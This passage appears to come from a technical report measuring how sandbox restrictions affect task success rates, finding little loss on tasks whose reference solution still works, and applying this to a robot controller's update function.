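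The restrictions lowered success mainly on tasks whose usual solution they blocked. On the 50 tasks whose reference solution still worked unchanged, success fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer can therefore estimate the drop in advance by running known solutions under the restrictions. The robot controller's update function needs neither the network nor special privileges, so strict isolation should have little effect on it beyond the time needed to start a container.
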